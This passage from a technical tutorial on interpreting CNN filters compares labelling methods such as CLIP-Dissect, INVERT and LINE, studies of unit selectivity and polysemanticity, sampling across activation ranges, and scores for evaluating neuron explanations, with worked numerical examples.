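The sum runs over the images whose captions mention attribute t, and s_f(x_j) is the filter's activation score for image x_j. The weight w_t is smaller for phrases that occur in many images, because "small bird" is less informative than "orange beak". The result is a filter-attribute distribution, in which every attribute has a probability of describing the filter. (Guo and Farrell print a product in their final formula, but part of their derivation uses a sum. In a product, a single image with a score of zero would rule out an attribute altogether.)

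A distribution has an advantage over a single label when a filter is polysemantic, because it can give more than one feature a high probability. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), another version of the work, gives the example of a filter that probably detects both "blue head" and "black head".

Guo and Farrell tested the distributions by showing people each filter's top images with its five most probable attributes and asking which attributes were present in most of the highlighted regions. People accepted 80.1% of the attributes overall: 93.9% of those ranked first, 92.9% of those ranked second, 89.8% of those ranked third, 74.3% of those ranked fourth and 53.2% of those ranked fifth. Guo and Farrell do not report an acceptance rate for random attributes, which is needed to interpret these results. Many birds have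 a black head or a white breast, so people would probably accept some random attributes too.

The formula also favors common attributes, even when the filter has no preference for them. Suppose that a filter ignores attributes and scores 1 on each of about 6,000 images. If w_t is the usual logarithm of the number of images divided by the number that mention the phrase, an attribute in 2,000 images gets 2,000 × ln 3 = 2,197, while one in 300 images gets 300 × ln 20 = 899. "Black crown" was among the ten most probable attributes for 179 filters, more than any other attribute, and Guo and Farrell point out that it is also the most frequent attribute in the captions. Dividing by the base rate, as enrichment does, would remove this effect.

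The formula also credits every attribute in a caption equally, so a filter that detects yellow heads gets some credit for detecting the colour of the same birds' feet. Guo and Farrell expect such errors to cancel out over many images, but they would not for confounded attributes, for example if every species with a yellow head also had black wings.

### Words that nobody attached to the images

CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions, makes it possible to do without labels and captions, because it can estimate how well any word fits any image. CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, takes a set of images and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It compares CLIP's estimates with the filter's activation scores and returns the word that matches best. The measure is a form of weighted pointwise mutual information:

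$$\log p(t\mid\text{top images})-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The first term is high for words that fit the top images. The second corrects for words that fit most images, and λ sets the strength of the correction. When λ is 1, the expression is the logarithm of the enrichment, so the method is close to a class tally that uses CLIP's estimates instead of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses a "soft" version, in which images can belong to the top group to varying degrees.

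MILAN, from the same year, writes a description instead of choosing a word, using a captioning network trained on people's descriptions of neurons. It can produce phrases that no list contains, but *LINE* criticises the descriptions for often being too specific when a neuron responds to something broad. INVERT goes back to labelled images but doesn't need outlines. For each label, it computes how often an image with the label excites the neuron more than an image without it. It can also join labels with "and", "or" and "not", for example to describe a polysemantic filter as "cat or car".

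*Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (Yang et al., 2022) describes filters with words from outside the training classes. *HINT* (2022) links neurons to concepts at several levels of generality, such as "dog" and "animal", much like grouping classes into superclasses.

### A language model that revises its guesses

In 2026, the newest methods combine language models with image generators, and researchers use CLIP-Dissect and INVERT mainly as the standard to beat. LINE is one of these newer methods. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names: the five whose photographs excite the neuron most, and five random ones for variety. It then repeats the following steps ten times:

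1. A small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator makes five realistic pictures of the concept, with varied angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the neuron's average response becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score go onto the scoreboard.

Finally, the language model generates one more phrase to sum up the three best concepts. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

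For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the highest-scoring concepts at the start were pool table (0.88), dumbbell (0.72) and barbell (0.62). The language model's third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46. The remaining seven were all variations on weights and bars, and none scored higher. Pool table had the best initial score, but no concept on the final list explains it well, so the neuron may also respond to a second feature that the search neglected. The LINE paper acknowledges that the search tends to pursue only the most promising idea. It also reports that the image generator could not draw some abstract proposals, such as "weighted axis", so a low score can mean a bad picture instead of a wrong concept.

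The developers compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, a 2025 method in which a language model summarises descriptions of the crops that excite a neuron. They used 100 neurons from each of six networks. The table averages their results for the four convolutional networks:

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| LINE, starting class names only | 0.90 | 0.052 |
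| LINE, different image generator | 0.93 | 0.055 |
| LINE, three labels | 0.97 | 0.087 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT, one label | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| INVERT, three labels | 0.91 | 0.061 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

AUC is the chance that a picture generated from the label excites the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, so a useless label scores about 0.5. The correlation is between the neuron's responses to real photographs and another model's estimates of how well the label fits each one.

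LINE has a clear lead on AUC, but the test favors it. LINE chooses labels by how strongly generated images excite the neuron, which is nearly what AUC measures, and the test uses the same image generator. The shared generator explains little of the lead, since changing LINE's generator lowers its AUC by only 0.02. The developers also removed the class names that the benchmark had added to the word lists of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, and those names had been improving both methods' results.

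The correlation does not use generated images, and LINE and Describe-and-Dissect score about the same on it. LINE ranks first in the developers' own average, but that average includes two networks of a different design, where a bug in the published Describe-and-Dissect code affected that method's results. The number of labels seems to matter more than the choice between these two methods. INVERT with three labels does slightly better than LINE with one, as one would expect if many neurons respond to several things.

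All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.056 accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in a neuron's responses. The model that scores the fit may lower the correlations somewhat, but a label with an AUC of 0.95 can still leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

LINE's labels are also less fine-grained than one would expect from its procedure. Across all six networks, the language model supplied the winning label for about 25% of the neurons, and the rest kept one of the starting names, which are ImageNet classes. For example, one neuron in a ResNet-50 got the label "peacock", with "bottlecap" a close second. The AUC for "peacock" was 0.99, but the label doesn't identify what peacocks and bottle caps have in common. The summary step produced "iridescence", which scored far lower. Round, colourful spots would be another candidate.

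These results come from the last layers of the networks, where features are more likely to be whole objects. In tests on earlier layers, LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8. But its developers warn that class names are a poor starting point for those layers, and that a method with a vocabulary of colours and textures may do better. A prompt for a realistic photo of a "horizontal edge" might well produce a table or a shelf. The search is also slow. It takes six to nine minutes per neuron, mostly to generate images, so a layer of 512 filters would take two to three days on one high-end processor.

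### Missing words and weaker responses

When the true feature is missing from the vocabulary, most of these methods return the nearest available word with no warning. *LINE* lists its labels for units in a ResNet-50 alongside those from DEXTER, another method based on generated images. DEXTER labeled one unit "window" and LINE labeled it "ipod". Both objects have a flat rectangular pane in a frame, so "framed rectangle" may be more accurate than either label. DEXTER labeled another unit "population" and LINE labeled it "graduation attire", and a crowd of people would fit both. Comparing labels from two methods with different vocabularies is an easy way to find such cases.

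Free-form descriptions reduce the problem but do not remove it. MILAN's phrases resemble those in its training data, and LINE's proposals depend on the class names it starts from. According to the LINE paper, the response to "graduation attire" was weak because none of those names had much to do with the feature. It therefore helps to add one's own candidates, whichever method scores them. For the vehicle filter, these should include "wheel", "tarmac", "boxy outline" and "horizontal edge". MAIA, a system in which a language model can also edit images and choose its own experiments, depends less on a fixed list.

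Most of the descriptions are also based only on the strongest responses. Zhou and colleagues' workers saw 60 images per unit, and LINE searches for whatever excites the neuron most. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of values, so for a filter that is active at 20% of positions, it ignores 97.5% of the places where the filter responds. INVERT uses every image, as does Guo and Farrell's formula. But Guo and Farrell's raters checked the attributes only against each filter's top images, so the 80.1% does not show whether the attributes also describe the images that excite the filter moderately.

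## What the strongest responses leave out

The vehicle filter's top 100 images include 41 of the 1,000 automobiles in the CIFAR-10 test set. Automobiles therefore make up 41% of the top 100 (the top-k share), but only 4.1% of all automobiles score above the cut-off (the coverage). The tally doesn't show how strongly the filter responds to the other 959.

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. A list of 100 can hold at most a tenth of a class of 1,000, so even a perfect automobile filter would have a coverage of 10%. In general,

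$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_c}{m_c}=E_c\times\frac{k}{m}$$

which here is 4.1 × 0.01. At a fixed k, then, coverage is just the enrichment on a different scale. It becomes useful when k grows. Take two invented filters that both have 41 automobiles in their top 100. Filter A responds to most of the remaining automobiles too, only less strongly, while filter B responds to them no more than to any other picture:

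| k | A: automobiles | A: share | A: coverage | B: automobiles | B: share | B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 0.41 | 4.1% | 41 | 0.41 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 390 | 0.39 | 39% | 128 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 900 | 0.30 | 90% | 322 | 0.11 | 32% |

A random list of 3,000 photographs would contain 30% of the automobiles, so at that length filter B's list is hardly better than chance. Filter B may detect something that only a few dozen of the photographs contain, such as a particular kind of grille. The top 100 photographs for each filter would not be enough to tell the two filters apart.

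### A unit with 59 butterflies in its top 60

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues examined how units in AlexNet respond to every image of a class. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. This probably makes the units look like better detectors than they are, because it excludes the images the network got wrong. They then analysed 233 filters in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) and nearly 5,000 units in the next two layers, fc6 and fc7. These later layers are fully connected, so each unit combines values from the whole image into a single number instead of producing a feature map.

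For each unit, they compared several measures:

- the top-k share of the leading class among the top 60 images, which they call precision;
- the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which compares class averages;
- the coverage before the first error, meaning the fraction of a class that outranks every image from every other class;
- the maximum informedness, which is the highest value of coverage + specificity − 1 at any threshold, where specificity is the fraction of images from other classes that fall below the threshold.

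The same network looked much more selective by some measures than by others. In fc7, 14 units had a top-60 share above 90%, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9. But the highest coverage before the first error, for any unit in the three layers, was 8%, in an fc7 unit with a top-60 share of 97% for Monarch butterflies. The other 92% of Monarch pictures excited this unit less than at least one picture of something else did.

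Gale and colleagues look most closely at another Monarch unit, number 1199 in fc6. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarchs, but these are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set. The rest are spread over the unit's whole activation range, and 72 (5.8% of all the Monarchs) give an activation of exactly 0.

The same data also show a strong preference for Monarchs. The unit's activation is 0 for about 83% of all images, compared with 5.8% of Monarchs. Its average activation for Monarchs is 39.2, and its selectivity index of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for the other images.

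Because fc6.1199 is fully connected, it is a poor guide to mid-level filters. The conv5 filters were less selective on both of the measures that make units look good. For each layer, this table gives the unit with the highest top-100 share and the unit with the highest selectivity index:

| Unit | Top-100 share | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| conv5.0 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| conv5.78 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
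| fc6.1199 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| fc6.582 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| fc7.255 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| fc7.31 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

In all three layers, different units lead on the two measures, and the units with the highest indexes have few images of any one class among their strongest responses. The index is also only slightly higher for a filter's first class than for its second, averaging 0.491 and 0.464 in conv5.

For each unit, Gale and colleagues also showed people 100 computer-generated images made to excite it and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 11 of the 256 conv5 filters (4.3%). When people agreed on an object, it matched the class of the filter's most exciting photograph about a third of the time, and never matched the class that excited the filter most on average. For filter 183, people said "dogs" and the top photograph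 showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class that excited it most on average was "monitor".

Filters outside the 4.3% may still detect something recognisable. Participants were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a filter for stripes or fur would not have counted. The mismatch with the class averages is more worrying, because someone relying on those averages alone would have called filter 183 a monitor filter.

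### Why most images above the threshold show something else

Gale and colleagues also set a threshold for each unit at the point of maximum informedness, which was 0.82 for fc6.1199. They report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold did not show Monarchs. Most of that follows from the base rate, since Monarchs make up only 1,241 of the 721,536 images, or 0.17%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the unit has little connection to Monarchs.

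Let r be the coverage, s the specificity and p the base rate. The share of the class among the images above the threshold is

$$\text{share}=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+(1-s)(1-p)}$$

For illustration, suppose that r and s are both 0.91, which gives an informedness of 0.82. The unit then catches 1,129 of the 1,241 Monarchs and correctly excludes 91% of everything else. But the remaining 9% of everything else is 64,827 images, so 98% of the images above the threshold are false alarms. Monarchs are still ten times as common above the threshold as in the whole set. With the same coverage and specificity, a more common class would look far better:

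| Base rate | Share above the threshold | False alarms | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 10% (CIFAR-10) | 53% | 47% | 5.3 |
| 0.17% (Monarchs) | 1.7% | 98% | 10 |

The published false-alarm share of more than 99% seems slightly too high. Gale and colleagues also give it for the unit with the best informedness (0.91), another that prefers Monarchs. Coverage can't exceed 1, so at that informedness at most 9% of the other images can be above the threshold. Even if all 1,241 Monarchs are above it too, false alarms make up no more than 98.1% of the images above the threshold.

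"False-alarm rate" can mean two different things here. The paper's methods section defines it as the fraction of images from other classes that score above the threshold, which is at most 9% for this unit. The results describe the fraction of images above the threshold that belong to other classes, which is about 98%. Both figures can be true of the same unit at the same threshold.

### Whether such a unit is a detector

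These results are good evidence that fc6.1199 isn't a Monarch detector in the everyday sense of a device that responds to Monarchs and nothing else. A threshold high enough to exclude nearly everything else misses 95% of the Monarchs, and one low enough to include most of them also includes tens of thousands of other pictures. But the results aren't evidence that the unit lacks a preference for Monarchs, since the enrichment is about 570 in the top 60 and about 10 at the much lower threshold in the example. Gale and colleagues accept this and conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

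They also say that the choice of standard is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that more than half of the class must score above some threshold, and most of the images above that threshold must belong to the class. This is very demanding when the class is rare. Half of the Monarchs is about 620 images, so fewer than 620 of the 720,295 other images could score above the threshold, which requires a specificity above 99.9%.

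Filters that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors did no better. Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. One filter in a VGG-16 trained on scenes had 53 buses in its top 100 images, almost 180 times the rate expected by chance, but it also responded at least weakly to about half of the pictures without buses. A filter in GoogLeNet had no buses in its top 100, although its average response to buses was more than three times its average for everything else. Buses are probably not what excites that filter most. Network Dissection assigned the label using a different collection of images and a measure of overlap, so the filter may respond to something that buses share with many other things, such as rows of windows.

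People who do speak of detectors can reasonably reply that a class label is the wrong standard. Zhou and colleagues, whose 75% threshold Gale and colleagues borrowed, did not require their workers to name a class. A unit for orange wings with black veins would miss Monarchs with folded wings and would correctly respond to similar butterflies of other species. Its coverage could be much higher if measured against the pattern instead of the species. Olah and colleagues note that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", and much of this disagreement seems to be about that difference.

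Weak responses also need not be errors. Olah and colleagues accept that a meaningful feature can be "noisy or imperfect", and report that the photographs that moderately excite InceptionV1's curve detectors generally contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle. Such a filter has low coverage at a high threshold because its feature comes in degrees.

I think both sides can be right about fc6.1199, but the reply needs evidence for each unit. Someone has to name the pattern and then check that images with it score higher than images of the same class without it. For the vehicle filter, that means measuring the coverage of both long horizontal edges and automobiles.

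### Filters that respond to unrelated things

The images below the top 100 may also include some that excite the filter for a different reason. The clearest examples come from polysemantic filters, such as the InceptionV1 unit mentioned earlier that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they deny that these share some subtle feature. Their evidence is that images generated to excite the unit contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

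Their explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several units that mainly detect other things. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a unit that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spread the car signal over several units that mostly detected dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. This saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, because later layers can distinguish the two from the pattern across several units.

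If each feature is a direction in a space with one dimension per unit, a layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units, with a little interference between them. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) also found that many units in image classifiers detected abstract but coherent concepts, while others detected several unrelated features.

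A class tally reveals that a filter is polysemantic only if the filter's features excite it about equally. Suppose a filter's activation averages 10 for dog faces and 7 for flowers, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. ImageNet's validation set has about 6,000 pictures of dogs, and the hundredth-highest activation among them would be about 12. A flower picture would have to be five standard deviations above the flower average to reach the top 100, so the list would almost certainly contain only dogs, and the tally would look like strong evidence that the filter detects only dogs.

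Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe a real filter of this kind. They built a program that displays every feature map in a network as it processes live camera video, and used it on a network nearly identical to AlexNet. The nine training images that most excited filter 2 in the fifth layer suggested that it detects dog faces, and none contained flowers. But its feature map was also active over flowers on a blanket in the camera's view. One camera picture is weak evidence that the filter also detects flowers, though flowers were partly visible in images generated to excite it.

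The label "human faces" is too narrow for filter 151 in the same layer. Its top nine images were all human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions in other pictures, so "faces" covers everything the researchers saw. ImageNet has no class for faces, so nobody could have found either label by tallying classes.

The number of images one inspects also affects how pure a filter seems. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* measured this in June 2026, using the vision-language model GPT-5.4 to judge each neuron's top 20 images. The networks were transformers, which have no convolutional filters, but the method of ranking and inspecting images is the same.

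The researchers compared neurons with and without close matches in an independently trained network. A close match is a neuron that responds in much the same way to the same images. In larger networks, the model classified more of the matched neurons, and fewer of the others, as responding to one feature. The model classified fewer neurons as single-feature when it was given more images, over a range of 2 to 50, though the decline began to level off at around 20. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same throughout, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

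They also tested whether the model had understood each neuron by asking it to pick out the images that excited the neuron from ten new ones. Five ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000, and the other five came at random from the bottom half. The model classified 79% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This is respectable, but it missed 30% of the images that did excite the neuron, even though they ranked just below the top 20, and the test did not include any moderately exciting images.

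A verdict of "one feature" is fairly easy to reach under the prompt, because a unifying pattern counts even if nobody can readily name it. The verdict also depends on how fine the categories are. The researchers point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if the category is mammals and two if it is species.

### How much the top images matter to the network

Ignoring the moderate responses would do little harm if they had little effect on the rest of the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on a ResNet-50. They set each filter's output to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer) on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then ranked the images by the filter's mean activation and calculated how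 much of the total change came from the images at the top.

The table gives the averages for the filters in the first layer and in the network's four main stages:

| Images included | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
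| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% |

An image in a filter's top 100 matters about ten times as much as an ordinary image in stage 4, and about three times as much in stage 2. But there are so few of these images that together they account for only 1.5% of the total effect, averaged over all the filters. By this measure, an explanation of a mid-level filter based on its top 100 images covers about 1% of what the filter does.

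The measure adds up the size of every change, whether silencing the filter helped or hurt, so tens of thousands of tiny, perhaps accidental changes can outweigh a few hundred large ones. Some of the effect at low activations may therefore have little to do with any feature.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked activations one range at a time in the last layer before the classifier. The results suggested that the network uses activations of every size. If it relied only on the highest, masking those should have changed its predictions far more than masking lower ones. The paper also applied an automatic labelling method to networks with random weights, to find out why some labels kept recurring. It concluded that these labels belong to "unspecialized activations", which have no link to specific behaviour and matter less than the others. The lower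 part of the range therefore deserves attention, though some of it is probably noise.

A filter's strongest and moderate responses can suggest quite different features. In Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50, neuron 136 in stage 4 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. The two may be more closely related than they look if many of those animals are huskies photographed in snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds across its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths. It is also possible to alter a network so that a filter's top images change while the network's accuracy stays the same.

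### Sampling across the range

The remedy is to look at images from the whole range of scores. *Feature Visualization* counts this among the main advantages of real photographs over generated images, which usually show only the extreme. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Score every image in the probe set and note how many score exactly 0.
2. Divide the scores above 0 into bands by their size, for example at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the highest score. Bands with equal numbers of images would work less well, because most of them would contain only weak responses.
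3. Draw the same number of images at random from each band, and from the images that score 0.
4. Mix the images together and hide their scores. For each one, have someone record whether the proposed feature is present, and note any other theme.
5. Sort the images back into their bands and calculate the fraction with the feature in each.
6. Multiply each fraction by the number of images in its band, to estimate how many images with the feature there are in the whole set and where they lie.

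Suppose that we do this for the vehicle filter, with 50 images per band and "long horizontal edge" as the proposed feature. The numbers are invented:

| Score, as a fraction of the highest | Images in band | Sampled images with the edge | Estimated total with the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 60 | 46 of 50 | 55 |
| 60–80% | 340 | 41 of 50 | 279 |
| 40–60% | 1,100 | 30 of 50 | 660 |
| 20–40% | 2,500 | 19 of 50 | 950 |
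| Above 0, up to 20% | 3,000 | 11 of 50 | 660 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 8 of 50 | 480 |

About 3,084 of the 10,000 images have such an edge, a base rate of 31%. Of the 1,500 images above the 40% line, 994 (66%) have one, so the enrichment is about 2.1 and the coverage is 32%. Horizontal edges clearly raise the score, but the description is incomplete, because about two-thirds of the images with such an edge fall below the line. Perhaps the filter needs an edge of a certain length or contrast, or one with something dark beneath it.

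The 480 images in the bottom row are the most useful to look at next. They have the proposed feature but do not excite the filter at all, so comparing them with high-scoring images may reveal what the description lacks. If they mostly contain faint edges, the proposed feature needs a minimum contrast. If their edges are as clear as those in the high-scoring images, either the proposed feature is wrong or something else in the images suppresses the filter.

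The notes on other themes can reveal a second feature. If 15 of the 50 images in the 40–60% band had no horizontal edge but showed antlers against the sky, the filter would probably be polysemantic. If a second feature accounts for a tenth of the images in a band, a random sample of 20 will miss it about 12% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of 50. The larger sample is also more likely to include several images with the second feature, and a single one is easy to dismiss.

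The estimates in the last column are rough, especially for the large bands. The 8 of 50 in the bottom row has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or about 155 images. If coverage matters, it is best to draw extra images from the largest bands.

An automatic version of this procedure appears in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), which extends Network Dissection beyond the top 0.5% of a filter's values. The method groups all the values above zero into clusters, then finds the combination of labels, such as "car or bus", that best overlaps the filter's active area in each cluster. The paper also reports a form of coverage for each combination, the fraction of images with the labelled thing in which the filter responds to it within that cluster's range. Moving the threshold produced different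 kinds of labels, so a label found at the conventional 0.5% describes only part of the filter's behaviour.

Oikarinen and Weng try to predict the score of every image. Their explanations are weighted sums, such as 2 × (probability that the image shows a dog) + 1 × (probability that it shows a pet). A program chooses up to ten concepts and their weights using 70% of the probe set, and the researchers test the predictions on another 20%. Unlike a label, a weighted sum can give a second feature a smaller weight instead of leaving it out. For neuron 136, the sum starts with snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). But the program can only use concepts from its list, and if dogs and snow often appear together in the photographs, it may give the weight to the wrong one.

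## Testing the hypothesis on new and altered images

Researchers test a hypothesis first on the half of the probe set they put aside at the start, then on photographs edited to separate the rival features, and finally on shapes drawn from scratch.

### Scoring a label on fresh photographs

Suppose that one person labels the vehicle filter "wheel" and another labels it "road vehicle". They take 1,000 fresh photographs and call the filter active on the 100 with the highest activation scores. Then they go through all 1,000 and mark which show wheels and which show road vehicles. With invented numbers:

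| Label | Photographs it fits | Of these, active | Share of active images | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 160 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| road vehicle | 200 | 78 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The last column is intersection over union, computed over whole images rather than over pixels as in Network Dissection. For wheels, it is 80 / (100 + 160 − 80) = 80/180.

The labels "wheel" and "road vehicle" fit the active images almost equally well. They differ on the images that leave the filter inactive, where "wheel" fits 80 and "road vehicle" fits 122. Finding this difference requires labelling the inactive images too.

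Most of the photographs fit both labels or neither, so it also helps to look at the ones that fit only one:

| Visible in the photograph | Photographs | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle with wheels | 140 | 70 (50%) |
| Wheels without a road vehicle | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Road vehicle, wheels hidden | 60 | 8 (13%) |
| Neither | 780 | 12 (1.5%) |

The filter is active equally often for pictures with wheels whether or not the wheels belong to a road vehicle, which is good evidence that it detects wheels. But it is still active far more often for vehicles with hidden wheels than for pictures without vehicles or wheels, so something else in vehicles probably matters too. That could be the long horizontal edge proposed earlier. To test this, someone would have to label the same photographs for edges, because a score can only compare features that people have labelled.

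### Which scores to trust

Researchers have used many different scores for this purpose. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of them into a common form and looked for the ones that can be fooled. (Their "recall" is the share of active images that fit the label, and their "precision" is what this reference calls coverage. Many other papers use the two words the other way round.)

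The example begins with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets and a probe set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active images | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU ranks the correct label, "pet", first. The share doesn't separate it from "animal", which is too broad, and coverage doesn't separate it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

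Two tests extend this idea to any score. The missing-labels test removes half of a correct label's marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random images until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall both times. Applied to the "wheel" label above, the tests give these average results:

| Marks | Share | Coverage | Accuracy | IoU | Correlation |
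|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (160) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Half removed (80) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Doubled (320) | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The share rises when half the marks are random, because a few of the added marks land on active images. Accuracy, the fraction of images on which the label and the filter agree, doesn't change when half the marks are lost. It is a poor score for any rare feature, because a label that fitted no image would also get 0.90 here, since the filter is inactive on 900 of the 1,000 images.

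Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated neurons and on real ones from image and text networks, and passed a score if it fell for more than 90% of the neurons every time. Five of the 18 passed:

- IoU;
- the F1 score, an average of share and coverage that stays low if either is low;
- the correlation between the filter's activation and the presence of the feature;
- cosine similarity, which resembles the correlation but does not subtract the averages first;
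- AUPRC, which combines share and coverage over all possible thresholds.

In the extra-labels test, the share of active images did not fall for any real neuron. Most of the human studies described so far rely on this score, including the 75% threshold of Zhou and colleagues. Many of the names these studies gave to features may therefore be too broad, though the failed test doesn't make them wrong.

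Scores that compare the filter's response to pictures of a concept with its response to other pictures can miss that a label is too narrow. If the concept is rare, half of its pictures excite the filter just as much on average as all of them, so narrowing the label barely changes the score. The AUC used to compare LINE with other methods is a score of this type, so the label "peacock" could reach 0.99 on a neuron that also responded strongly to bottle caps.

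Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. They also tried the scores on units whose correct label they knew, mostly from final layers, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation did best at 0.88, while the share of active images got 0.67. IoU and F1 both got 0.81, hardly better than coverage at 0.80, although coverage had failed the missing-labels test. One likely reason correlation did better than IoU is that IoU needs a cut-off between active and inactive, which discards information that correlation uses. When a filter has no natural cut-off, correlation is the better choice.

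### Paying people to look beyond the top images

Computing the correlation requires a label for every image in the probe set. Testing one label for one neuron on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with three raters per image, costs about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost to 72 cents in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

Most of the saving comes from the choice of images. A random sample of 90 would usually contain no example of a rare concept, so the method is more likely to draw images on which the neuron's activation and an estimate of the concept's presence are both far from average. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and takes little compute. To correct for the unequal sampling, the method weights each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This gave the same accuracy as random sampling with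 about a thirtieth of the images.

Raters also make mistakes, in about 13% of judgements by their measurement. When a concept is rare, most of the yes answers are then false alarms, as in the Monarch example. If two raters both say that an image shows a lizard, and one image in a hundred does, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.87^2\times0.01}{0.87^2\times0.01+0.13^2\times0.99}=0.31$$

and the method counts the image as 0.31 of a lizard instead of a whole one.

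They applied this to 100 neurons from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a transformer, with one label per neuron from each of five methods. The average correlations, without SigLIP's estimates in the combined ratings, were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
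| INVERT, one label | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method of weighted sums, limited here to a single term. The researchers think it did best because it tries to fit the whole range of activations, while most of the other methods focus on the highest ones. That is plausible, though on the ResNet its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages (about 0.01 each). More importantly, all the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.178 accounts for about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and rating errors explain only some of the shortfall.

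### Whether people can predict a filter from its top images

Another test leaves out the label and checks whether people who have seen a filter's top images can predict how it will respond to a new one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for filters throughout InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a filter and nine from the bottom of its range, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were computer-generated. People who saw no examples did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

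Experts were no better than lay people, and filters known for being easy to interpret gave much the same results as randomly chosen ones. The number of examples mattered a good deal. Accuracy fell to 73% when people saw only one strongly exciting photograph and none from the bottom of the filter's activation range.

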